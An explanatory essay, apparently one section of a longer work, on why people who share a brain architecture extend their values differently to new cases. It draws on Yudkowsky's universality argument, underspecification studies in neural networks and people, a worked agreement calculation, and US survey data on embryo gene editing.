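# Why people with the same brain architecture extend their values differently

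## The argument from human disagreement, and what it means to share a brain architecture

Human brains share one basic design, with the same major parts, connected in much the same way, and the same learning mechanisms. Yet people disagree about whether parents may edit an embryo's genes, whether a copy of a mind in a computer would be a person, and what humanity should become. The argument from human disagreement is that if one design can produce people who answer such questions differently, then the design alone does not determine how a mind extends its values from familiar cases to cases unlike any it has met, a process called moral extrapolation.

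Philosophers have drawn conclusions from moral disagreement since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that some people think a thing is good while others think it is bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The argument here is about minds rather than morality. Someone who believes in moral truth can accept it, because two people with the same kind of brain might extend their values differently and one of them might be right. The argument matters in practice because some people hope to make a safe artificial mind by copying the human brain.

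### Brain emulation and the hope placed in it

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the right outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a large language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain of the person who wrote it. An emulation would find the memory or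 report that there was none. The language model would have the same problem with a moral question that the diarist never wrote about.

To make an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain, preserve the brain after death, slice it, image the slices, trace which neuron connects to which, and fit a working model to the result. They have got furthest with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies, and whole-brain fly models that predict neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording lags behind mapping, and no team has yet recorded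 more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

The cost of mapping brains is falling, though. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that newer AI methods had made correction cost about as much as imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre pieces. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on that goal.

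Most proposed uses of brain emulation are in medicine and basic science. But Zanichelli and colleagues also mention people who anticipate AI whose architecture mirrors our own, which might make it easier to align with human values. They give the idea one sentence and do not defend it, since their report leaves ethical questions aside. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds the hopes that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period and, in the longer run, serve as a "ground-truth" for human values.

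The alignment hope is roughly that a machine that works as the brain works will extend its values as humans do. The reasoning is that when people meet a situation nobody has met before, they extend their values to it in ways that are at least recognisably human, and whatever does the extending is in the brain. A machine built on other principles might match us on every familiar case and then do something bizarre on a new one. This contrast is fair, since according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a companion summary, today's AI architectures differ fundamentally from brains despite the similar vocabulary. But if humans extend their values in many different ways, a brain-like machine will do it in one of those ways, and knowing that it is brain-like will not tell anyone which.

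### Three layers of a mind

It helps to separate three things that a phrase like "how the brain works" runs together.

Brain architecture is the design that human brains share: their parts, how these connect, how the brain learns, and which drives are built in. Individual tuning means inborn differences of degree within that design, such as how strongly someone feels fear or empathy. Learned content is what a person has acquired through experience, including beliefs, habits, attachments and moral rules.

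Marta, a hypothetical nurse, would allow doctors to edit an embryo's DNA to prevent a fatal childhood disease but not to make the child taller. The future child and that child's descendants would carry the change.

Her brain architecture gives her ordinary, easily overlooked capacities that her opponents also have. She can picture a child who does not exist yet and care what happens to it. She feels disgust, notices unfairness, and picks up rules from the people around her, which she then applies to strangers. Without these capacities, embryo editing would not strike her as a moral question.

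Her tuning might determine how much weight she gives each of these. Perhaps Marta feels other people's pain very sharply and is only mildly squeamish about laboratories. Someone who is very squeamish and feels others' pain only mildly could look at the same sick child and recoil from the procedure. A person with a strong fear of rare disasters might dwell on the chance of a mistake that passes down through ten generations.

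Her view also depends on what she has learned. She has nursed children with the disease. She has read about governments that sterilised people they considered unfit, which left her with a rule against ranking children by quality. She believes the technique usually works. If she had grown up in a church that taught her an embryo is already a person, she might have opposed all of it, even with the same inborn makeup.

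None of this is evidence, and an opinion is not simply the sum of the layers. A sensitive child may avoid hospitals and so never learn what Marta learned there. Still, the example shows why "she thinks so because of her brain" is true but explains almost nothing, since all three layers are in her brain.

The layers also pose different problems for copying a mind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most current wiring maps lack the molecular details that determine how strong connections are and how easily neurons fire, and most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. If tuning depends largely on that chemistry, a copy of the wiring alone could keep much of what a person had learned but lose their temperament.

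### Why complex brain machinery must be nearly universal

The best-known argument that humans share a brain architecture is in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment. The argument is based on how natural selection builds anything complex.

A complex adaptation, such as an eye or the circuitry for an emotion, needs many genes that work together, and evolution has to add them one at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only in people who also have gene A. If B would raise the number of surviving children by 3 percent in people with A, and one person in ten has A, then B's average advantage is only 0.3 percent. Selection begins to favour B strongly once A is common. The same is true of gene C, which depends on both A and B, and of each later gene that depends on the earlier ones. Each new part is therefore added to parts that nearly everyone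 already has.

Suppose instead that the genes for a complex adaptation were scattered across a species. Yudkowsky imagines six interdependent genes, each independently present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even then, each parent passes on only half of their genes. If one parent has a single copy of each of the six, the other parent has none, and the genes are inherited independently, a child gets the full set with probability one in 64. The combination breaks up within a generation or two, so it is too rare and short-lived for selection to favor it often.

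Once A is universal and B, C and D have come to rely on it, a mutation that would otherwise improve A may break the other three. Selection then removes the mutation, so the old machinery stays in place. This is why some of the genes that direct human embryonic development have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. Yudkowsky compares the result to a thin froth of variation above a deep, still pool.

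Yudkowsky makes an exception for sex differences, which can be complex because neither sex ever drives the other to extinction. Otherwise, if the argument works, everyone has the same complex mental equipment unless a mutation has disabled part of it. Einstein and the village idiot have very nearly the same brain design. As support, Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He also cites the claim that people in every known culture show joy, fear, disgust and a few other emotions with the same facial expressions.

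Readers immediately objected to the essay, and some of their objections have merit. One pointed out that B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has A, provided that B does no harm elsewhere. B then has a fifth of the advantage it would have if everyone had A. So "nearly universal" overstates how common A must be before selection can favor B. The objection is weaker in the case of six scattered genes, where the advantage almost vanishes.

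Others brought up animals with more than one body plan within a sex, such as fig wasps, some of whose males have wings while others are wingless fighters. A decent reply is that every male can carry the genes for both forms, with a switch that selects one during development, so the machinery would still be universal. But this also means that a universal design with switches can produce quite different adults.

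### What the universality argument leaves free

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to complicated machinery, not to differences of degree. He acknowledges that one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, though both will have wings. A single gene that makes fear a little stronger does not depend on other particular genes, so it can remain in half the population indefinitely or spread quickly. Even if everyone has the machinery for pity, some people may feel more of it than others.

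*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala 2010) supports this point with evidence from *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. The book grants that people have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years, but there has been time for small changes. DNA from skeletons shows that nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk in adulthood 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and about 80 percent of people there have it now. Breeders have changed the temperament of animals even faster. A Russian scientist turned wild foxes into friendly ones in forty years. Border collies learn a new command after about five repetitions, while basset hounds need 80 to 100 to obey a quarter of the time, yet nobody supposes that the two breeds have different kinds of brain.

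Breeders select far more harshly than nature usually does, so the dogs and foxes show what selection can do but don't measure what happened to humans. Cochran and Harpending also claim that human populations differ in psychology because of recent selection. That claim is contested, but the argument from disagreement doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that individuals differ in tuning, which twin studies and brain measurements can test directly.

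Some commenters on Sotala's post guessed that one kind of tuning could affect extrapolation itself. They suggested that people on the autism spectrum are more drawn than others to consistent systems of principle, and more willing to overrule a gut reaction that conflicts with the system. They offered no data. If any inborn trait does work this way, its effect would be hard to see in familiar cases, where principle and gut reaction mostly agree. In a new case where they conflict, one person would follow the principle despite the discomfort, while another would take the discomfort as a sign that the principle no longer applied.

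The universality argument does not apply to learned content, as Yudkowsky agreed when a reader asked whether the essay's reasoning also covered ideas. He explained that people can make large jumps in ideas by changing many parts at once. A prophet or philosopher can rewrite a whole moral code in one book, for example, while evolution has to pass through a long series of small steps, each useful on its own.

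### Identical computers, different software

Two months after the essay, a reader of the same blog used this gap as a counter-argument in a reply to Yudkowsky's wider theory of morality. The reply borrowed a term from that theory.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. "Volition" means what someone wants in this deeper sense, and "extrapolated" means that the AI works out these improved wishes instead of asking people what they want now. The wishes are "coherent" where different people's wishes converge, and the AI should act on them there and hold back where they conflict.

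The reader's objection began with computers of the same make and model, which have identical hardware but run different software depending on what their owners install. The reader then described a "something maximizer", a device that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is given. If one device is given a paperclip and an identical one is given a pencil, the first will fill the world with paperclips and the second with pencils, and there is no reason to expect them ever to agree. Asking what a something maximizer would want on reflection makes no sense until it has been given an object. The reader suspected that human morality also contains blank spaces that experience fills in, perhaps permanently.

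The something maximizer proves that one design can lead to opposite values, but it doesn't show that humans work the same way. It has a single blank where all of its values should go, whereas people start with hunger, fear, attachment to their children and much else. The reader partly conceded this by adding that, in practice, people seem to hold similar basic values and rank them differently, as when one culture prefers death with honour to life in disgrace. Much also depends on whether experience fills the blanks "for good". They matter much less if people can revise the values experience gave them once they see where those values came from.

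Yudkowsky told his critics in the same discussion that he did not claim all humans would end up in the same moral frame, but he thought people usually underestimate their psychological unity. If humans did fall into groups with separate basic values, he expected the lines to follow age, sex or neurological damage, rather than to divide Muslims from Christians. One would predict this if brain architecture mostly determined people's basic values and reflection could undo most of what culture had added. His critics doubted that reflection could undo that much.

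### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. People share a brain architecture.
2. They judge new cases differently.
3. Some of these differences are fundamental disagreements, which would remain if both sides knew the same facts and reasoned without error.
4. Idealized reflection, the imagined process of thinking longer about one's values with more knowledge and fewer errors, would not remove all of these disagreements.

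Therefore brain architecture alone does not fix moral extrapolation.

Let *A* stand for a person's architecture and *E* for the values that the person would apply to new cases after idealized reflection. If architecture fixes moral extrapolation, then *E* is a function of *A*, and any two people with the same *A* have the same *E*. But under the premises, two people have the same *A* and different *E*, so *E* is not a function of *A*. Something besides *A* must therefore affect *E*. Tuning and learned content are the obvious candidates. Another is path dependence, since the outcome of reflection may depend on the order in which a person meets arguments and experiences.

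The first two premises would be enough if only people's present opinions mattered. The argument needs the third and fourth because a defender of the shared-brain view can deny that present opinions are the real output. On this view, Marta may be mistaken about what her own values imply. She may misunderstand what an embryo is, or an old taboo she no longer endorses may still be biasing her judgement. If these mistakes were corrected, she and her opponent might agree.

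Premises 3 and 4 look alike, but it is possible to accept one and reject the other. A disagreement is fundamental if it survives the correction of facts and reasoning while the two people's values stay the same. But reflection can change values too. Two people who agree on all the facts might spend years together, come to care about considerations that had not moved them before, and end up with more similar values. Someone who expects this can accept premise 3 today and still reject premise 4.

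Logically, a single pair of people is enough for the conclusion, provided both have ordinary, working brains. If one of them lacks empathy because of an injury, the defender will say that their architectures differ, and premise 1 no longer holds for that pair. But one eccentric pair wouldn't trouble anyone who hopes for safe emulations. They need to know how common such pairs are and how far apart the two people end up, and the argument alone doesn't establish either.

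### What counts as architecture

So far, "architecture" has meant the shared design without the tuning. Much of the argument's strength depends on using the word in this narrow sense.

Suppose "architecture" included tuning. Marta's architecture would then include her sharp empathy and her calm about laboratories, and almost nobody else would have quite the same one, so Premise 1 would be false. A defender could say that each person's architecture does fix how that person extends their values, and that people disagree because their architectures differ slightly. Disagreement between ordinary people could not refute this. A critic would have to find two people with the same tuning who still reach different values on reflection, and the closest natural match is a pair of identical twins.

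In the narrow sense, premise 1 is fairly safe. Yudkowsky's reasoning supports it directly, and the objections to that reasoning mostly concern the froth. This reading makes the conclusion easier to reach but also weaker. It rules out that the human design alone determines what someone will think of a new case. It does not rule out that design and tuning together determine it, and that reflection would remove the influence of learned content.

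Comparing people to computers hides this gap. Two computers of the same model are alike in every part that matters, so when they behave differently, the software must be responsible. Two people are like machines of the same model that left the factory with their sensors and amplifiers set to different levels. When they disagree, the cause might be what they have learned or how they were set, and the disagreement alone cannot show which.

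Even the narrow conclusion matters a lot to someone who wants to build an AI on brain-like principles and train it from scratch, because they would be copying only the design that people share. A team that scanned one person's brain would also copy that person's tuning and learned content. The team would not need to assume that people in general extend their values in the same way, but it would have to trust how this person does it.

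## How people who agree on familiar cases come to disagree on new ones

Two people with the same kind of brain can learn right and wrong from nearly the same examples and still form different rules. As long as the rules give the same answer in every case the two people encounter, neither has a reason to suspect a difference. They find out when the rules give different answers in a new case.

### Several rules can fit the same examples

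This is easiest to see in artificial neural networks, because researchers can train many copies of one design and control everything the copies learn from. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closed before its partner opened. Every invalid string broke both conditions, so a network could get every answer right by either counting the brackets or checking their order.

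All 270 networks got at least 99 percent of familiar strings right. Li and colleagues then tried strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, while others rejected most of them. A few based their answers only on the first bracket, a crude shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. The number of layers mattered, since networks with a single layer never learned to check the order. But networks with two or three layers could learn either to check the order or only to compare the numbers, depending on the training settings and on chance factors such as their random initial connection strengths.

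In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained a language model called BERT 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentence, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. This is usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training process as underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data.

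Networks do this, and so do people. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, asked volunteers to imagine a Martian organism that absorbs one substance and releases another. The volunteers saw how much it absorbed, guessed how much it would release, and then saw the right answer. The amounts absorbed lay between 80 and 120, and over that range the amount released formed a V with its lowest point at 100.

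The volunteers then guessed for amounts as low as 50 and as high as 150, without being corrected. The 71 who had learned the familiar range well had all been given the same lessons, but 16 continued the V, 12 made it turn back down and up again like a wave, and 43 gave roughly flat answers close to what they had already seen. For an amount of 150, the V gives about 120 and the wave about 32, and nobody had seen a value above 52 in training.

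The same can happen with explicit rules about conduct. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm where mice must visit the red barn and the yellow barn, then asked whether a mouse may also visit the green barn. On a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), the average answer was 4.02, but individual answers varied so widely that the average was not reliably different from the midpoint. Of 33 children aged four to six who heard a simpler version, 23 said the mouse was not allowed to go.

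Other rules left much less room for disagreement. When two rules each forbade a barn, adults inferred that the green barn was allowed, with an average of 5.74. When two rules each allowed a barn, they inferred that the green one was forbidden. So people often fill gaps in rules the same way, even when logic does not require it.

### Finland, Costa Rica and the Bay Area trains

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) used this kind of ambiguity to explain moral disagreement. He begins with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from the worst possible to the best possible, but Latin American countries rank highest when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel.

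A child learning the word "happy" might hear her father say that a millionaire with a loving family must be happy, and her mother say that a prisoner in chronic pain must be sad. Both examples fit a concept based on how people rate their lives as well as one based on positive emotion. Two children who hear the same examples could therefore learn different concepts, perhaps because of some random difference at the start. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they would disagree about how Costa Rica compares with Finland. Alexander admits to not knowing how children really learn words, so this is an illustration rather than evidence.

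Some evidence suggests that people overlook such differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. People gave the same answer 88 percent of the time when a question was repeated, so they were not guessing, but two different people agreed only about half the time. Yet participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did. None of the questions were moral, and people's ideas of right and wrong may vary less than their ideas of animals. Marti and colleagues also cite the linguist William Labov, who found that people disagree more about oddly shaped cups and bowls than about typical ones.

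Alexander thinks morality works in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But their principles lead to very different outcomes once someone has the power to carry them out fully. A utilitarian might have to fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer might fill it with people singing hymns.

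Alexander compares this to the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. After West Oakland, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Familiar moral cases are like the shared route. People learned their morals from these cases, and some learned different rules than others, but the rules gave the same answers, so the familiar cases could not reveal the difference.

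A single person can have this problem too. Alexander describes his own morality as something like following every train line at once. That works as far as West Oakland. Beyond it, going to Richmond means abandoning the green line and going to Warm Springs means abandoning the red one, and both feel terrible. Such a person does not yet have an answer to the new case, and may eventually settle on one by chance.

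The essay's title comes from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which explains why the tallest people are not the best basketball players, even though height helps. Strength, agility and coordination also matter, and having the most of everything would take a great deal of luck. Alexander came to doubt that this was the right picture, so the essay switches to the train map. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, but a religious believer would see a universe converted into blissful nerve tissue as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome.

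### Ann and Ben

A small calculation shows how the same two people can produce both pictures. Suppose every act has two features, *x* for how much it improves human welfare and *y* for how far it respects nature. Each is standard normal, so it follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The correlation *r* measures how closely the two go together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls).

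Ann and Ben both judge an act by its effect on welfare, *x*, and its effect on nature, *y*. Ann cares more about welfare and scores each act 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*, while Ben cares more about nature and scores it 0.3*x* + 0.7*y*. Each approves of any act with a positive score. Planting trees in a hot city might have *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, so both score it 1 and approve. A dam that brings electricity but floods a valley might have *x* = 1 and *y* = −1. Ann scores it 0.4 and approves, while Ben scores it −0.4 and does not.

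To find out how often they agree, start with how closely their scores track each other. The variance of Ann's scores, which is the standard deviation squared, is 0.7² + 0.3² + 2(0.7)(0.3)*r*, or 0.58 + 0.42*r*. Ben's is the same, since he has the same two weights in the other order. The covariance, which measures how far their scores move together, is 2(0.7)(0.3) + (0.7² + 0.3²)*r*, or 0.42 + 0.58*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between their scores:

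*c* = (0.42 + 0.58*r*) / (0.58 + 0.42*r*)

The next step turns *c* into a rate of agreement. As Lewis explains, if you draw two variables as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. (The essay calls this R-square, but it is the plain correlation.) Arccos turns the cosine back into the angle.

Now picture all the acts as a round cloud of dots, with Ann's arrow and Ben's arrow starting at its centre. Draw a line through the centre at right angles to Ann's arrow. She approves of every dot on the arrow's side of this line. Do the same for Ben. The two lines cross at the same angle as the arrows, and Ann and Ben disagree about the dots in the two opposite wedges between the lines. A full turn is 2π, so the two wedges together hold a share of the dots equal to 2 × arccos(*c*) / 2π. The chance that Ann and Ben agree about an act is what remains:

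1 − arccos(*c*)/π

| Correlation between welfare and respect for nature (*r*) | Correlation between Ann's and Ben's scores (*c*) | Angle between the arrows | How often they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 10° | 94% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 44° | 76% |
| −0.9 | −0.50 | 120° | 33% |

At *r* = 0.9 they disagree about one act in 17. These are nearly always close calls, and each could attribute the disagreement to a bad mood or a missed fact. At *r* = −0.9 they agree less than half the time. Most of these acts are like the dam, with *y* roughly equal to −*x*. Ann's score is then about 0.4*x* and Ben's about −0.4*x*, so each likes what the other dislikes, even though neither has changed their values. A new technology could cause this kind of disagreement if it offered large gains in welfare mainly by remaking living things.

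The calculation also applies to a single person who holds both rules and is comfortable only when they agree. That person would be torn over 6 percent of acts at *r* = 0.9, 24 percent at *r* = 0 and 67 percent at *r* = −0.9.

It also helps with Alexander's doubt. Suppose Ann searches a vast number of acts and finds one that scores four standard deviations above the mean on her scale. On Ben's scale, the expected score of such an act is 4*c* standard deviations above the mean. At *r* = 0.9 that is 3.9, so Ben would be delighted too, just as a grip-strength champion still has a strong arm. At *r* = −0.9 it is about −2, and Ben would be appalled. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested that the two pictures show a single process, with a correlation near one in the first and near zero in the second. This is nearly right, but the train map requires a negative correlation between Ann's and Ben's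 scores, because at zero Ben would find Ann's favourite act average. Differences like this are one reason some writers on AI believe in the fragility of value, the claim that a world optimized hard for slightly wrong values would lose almost everything worthwhile.

Different experiences could lead people to weigh moral rules and consequences differently. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants read what happened next. For a randomly chosen half, the cost–benefit choice always turned out well and following the rule turned out badly. For the rest, the outcomes were reversed. The share making the cost–benefit choice rose from 52 percent on the first dilemma to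 68 percent on the last in the first group, and fell from 56 to 44 percent in the second. In later experiments, what participants learned also affected their decisions about real donations. Two people who start out alike could therefore come to disagree because one of them was lucky when breaking rules. But 13 fictional choices can't easily show how far a lifetime of real ones would move someone.

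The mechanism explains how people can diverge, but not how much they do, because the weights and correlations here are invented. If Ann's weights were 0.52 and 0.48, and Ben's were the reverse, they would still agree on about 89 percent of acts at *r* = −0.9. A defender of the shared-brain view can accept the mechanism and reply that human brains keep people's weights about that close.

A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes a similar argument. The commenter grants that correlations tend to break at extremes, which should make us expect more moral disagreement, but argues that human brains are very similar and that people have converged on much of morality even though modern life is far from the conditions in which humans evolved. The commenter adds that people with conflicting values can negotiate and trade. That would make their disagreements less dangerous,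 but it would not make their values more alike.

### What two features and two weights leave out

The calculation assumes that Ann and Ben already have a weight for everything that matters. Suppose a new case adds a third feature, such as whether the patient who wakes up after an operation is a copy of the one who fell asleep. Ann may find that this matters enormously to her, and Ben that he doesn't care. They couldn't have predicted this from their long record of agreement, because no earlier case involved a copy. They could disagree about copying even if they gave identical weights to welfare and nature.

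Real moral rules may not be weighted sums, either. Someone might refuse to break a promise whatever the benefit, or care about wild animals only once a species is close to extinction. This person could give the same answers as Ann in everyday life, where the benefits are small and the species are common, and differ from her only when the stakes are very high.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people might deliberately choose a rule. Ann never chose 0.7 and 0.3. Those numbers describe how she reacts, and she doesn't have to keep reacting that way in an unfamiliar case.

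### Extending values by intuition and by theory

Some people extend their values to new cases by intuition, often judging a case by its similarity to ones they know. Others use theory, looking for a principle behind their judgements of familiar cases and following it even where the result feels wrong.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares theorizing to drawing a curve through points on a graph. The points are a person's intuitions about particular cases, and the curve is a principle. A simple curve will miss some of the points, and the theorist has to decide how many misses to accept. The alternative is to skip the curve and follow intuition in every case, which fits the intuitions perfectly. Carlsmith asks why anyone would draw a curve if it does not bring them closer to an objective moral truth.

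Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* that if intuitions are prone to error, a good moral theory should conflict with some of them, just as a scientist's curve misses some noisy measurements. Beckstead therefore advises people to trust their intuitions less and not to drop a moral view over a few counterexamples. But this assumes that intuitions can be wrong about something. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for following theory beyond one's intuitions presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Without realism, there may be no justification at all. Alexander similarly thinks that the divergence of moral views on new cases is a problem only for people like himself, who think that morality depends on our own conception of it. So two people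 with the same intuitions might treat a new case differently because they disagree about what morality is.

The volunteers with the Martian organism who had found the V followed it to values more than twice as high as any they had seen, while those who had memorised examples mostly stayed within the familiar range. Moral judgements may extend in roughly the same way. A theory can lead someone to approve of things unlike anything they have approved of before, and two theorists with slightly different principles can reach very different conclusions. Intuition is probably more cautious, but it gives no clear guidance when a case resembles two familiar ones, such as a mind running on a computer, which is like a person in some ways and a recording in others.

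People may also lean towards one approach by temperament, as some commenters on Sotala's essay guessed. Herzog and Goldwater found that people who looked for rules in one task tended to do so in others, with modest correlations of about 0.25 to 0.4 among the three most similar tasks. This tendency had no detectable link to working memory. A simple instruction can also change how people learn. And some of those who seemed to be memorising examples had looked for a rule and failed to find it, as 17 of 44 people reported for one task. The study included no moral choices, so it doesn't confirm the commenters' guess.

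### Classical and negative utilitarians

Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians, in the simplest version, want only to reduce suffering. The two groups agree on most ordinary cases. Both would treat the sick, feed the hungry and ban torture, because relieving people's misery usually makes them happier as well.

The same method works with a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian in place of Ann and Ben. Let *x* be the happiness an act adds and *y* the suffering it prevents. The classical utilitarian scores the act *x* + *y*, and the negative utilitarian scores it *y*. They agree 93 percent of the time when *r* is 0.9, 75 percent when it is 0, and 57 percent when it is −0.9.

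Suppose someone could create a billion people, most of them very happy and a few in agony. The classical utilitarian would approve if the happiness outweighed the agony, while the negative utilitarian would object. If someone could painlessly end all life, the negative utilitarian would have a reason to do it, while the classical utilitarian would normally be horrified. Alexander similarly thinks utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. Once it becomes easy, one version favours creating as many happy people as possible and another favours no more births, and to him "they both seem awful".

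The calculation is right about the cause of this disagreement. Adding happiness and preventing suffering go together in ordinary life, but the power to create or end lives separates them. However, the calculation counts every act equally, so 57 percent agreement sounds tolerable even when one of the disagreements is about whether anyone should exist. The two utilitarians have also stated their principles, so they can work out in advance where they will disagree, whereas the calculation assumes they picked up their rules without noticing. Some utilitarians may have disagreed about a case like the end of all life first, and chosen their theories because of it.

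## What people think of new technologies and transhumanist options

Ann and Ben are invented, but surveys can give some idea of whether real people who agree on familiar cases disagree on new ones. The most useful survey subjects are technologies that hardly anyone grew up with a rule about, such as embryo editing and mind uploading. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond present human limits, welcome most of these technologies, but many other people find them alarming.

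### Editing embryos

*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that a New York startup called Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, although making a baby this way is currently illegal.

Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on human gene editing*, surveyed 2,517 American adults in October 2025. They told respondents that changes to the germline pass to a person's children and grandchildren, and that such editing can treat diseases or enhance traits. Respondents then rated how much they agreed with several statements. The table combines the three levels of agreement into one figure and the three levels of disagreement into another.

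| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to edit the germline" | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| "Humanity should not have the power to edit the germline" | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not edit the germline" | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| "Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of germline human gene editing" | 29% | 27% | 44% |

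Many people support germline editing and many oppose it, but opponents are more numerous and more certain. Nearly a fifth of people strongly agreed that it is wrong, while only 5 percent strongly agreed that it would be irresponsible not to do it.

"Neither agree nor disagree" was the most common answer to each of the four statements, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from people who have no real view. But answers from people without views would not differ by religion. Renner and colleagues found that 48 percent of Protestants expected human gene editing to have little or no benefit for society, compared with 21 percent of atheists and agnostics. The gap between parties was almost as large, with 51 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats expecting little or no benefit.

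Highly religious Americans are more likely than less religious ones to object to editing babies' genes. Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* (2022) draws on a November 2021 survey of 5,107 American adults. Respondents considered widespread gene editing that would greatly reduce babies' risk of serious disease, and chose whether it was "meddling with nature" that "crosses a line we should not cross" or no different from other ways people have always tried to better themselves. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 52 percent chose the first answer and 46 percent the second. The first was the choice of 72 percent of those who pray daily, attend services weekly and call religion very important, while 64 percent of those for whom religion matters little chose the second.

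Pew asked a similar question in 2016. Bryan County News' *How religious commitment affects people's reactions to medical advancements* reported that 64 percent of highly religious people and 28 percent of the least religious thought such editing crossed the line, a gap of 36 points. In 2021 the two groups were 38 points apart in the share who saw editing as ordinary self-improvement, so the gap had probably not narrowed.

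Opinion also depends on what the gene editing is for. In a Pew survey of 2,537 adults in April and May 2018, 72 percent thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. A majority thought boosting a baby's intelligence would take technology too far, according to Medical Xpress' *Public views of gene editing for babies* (2018). Many respondents thus drew a similar line to Marta, the nurse who would edit out a fatal disease but not add height.

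Religion divided people here too. Christianity Today's *Intelligent Designer Babies* (2018) reports that 57 percent of the highly religious accepted treating a disease present at birth. Axios' *The big picture* (2018) reports that 46 percent of the highly religious accepted reducing the risk of a disease later in life, compared with 73 percent of the least religious.

A change of wording can evidently move the majority from one side to the other, so none of these percentages is a fixed fact about Americans. In a 2016 poll by the news site STAT and Harvard's school of public health, most people opposed altering the genes of unborn babies, even to prevent serious inherited diseases (Center for Genetics and Society, *STAT-Harvard poll*, 2016). When Pew asked people that year whether they would want gene editing to help prevent diseases in their own baby, 48 percent said they would and 50 percent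 said they would not (quoted in Jerz's Literacy Weblog). None of these versions of the question produced anything close to agreement.

### Choosing between embryos

In embryo selection, a fertility clinic creates several embryos and uses many genes at once to estimate each one's chances of developing certain conditions or traits. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without changing its DNA. Companies already sell this kind of genetic test.

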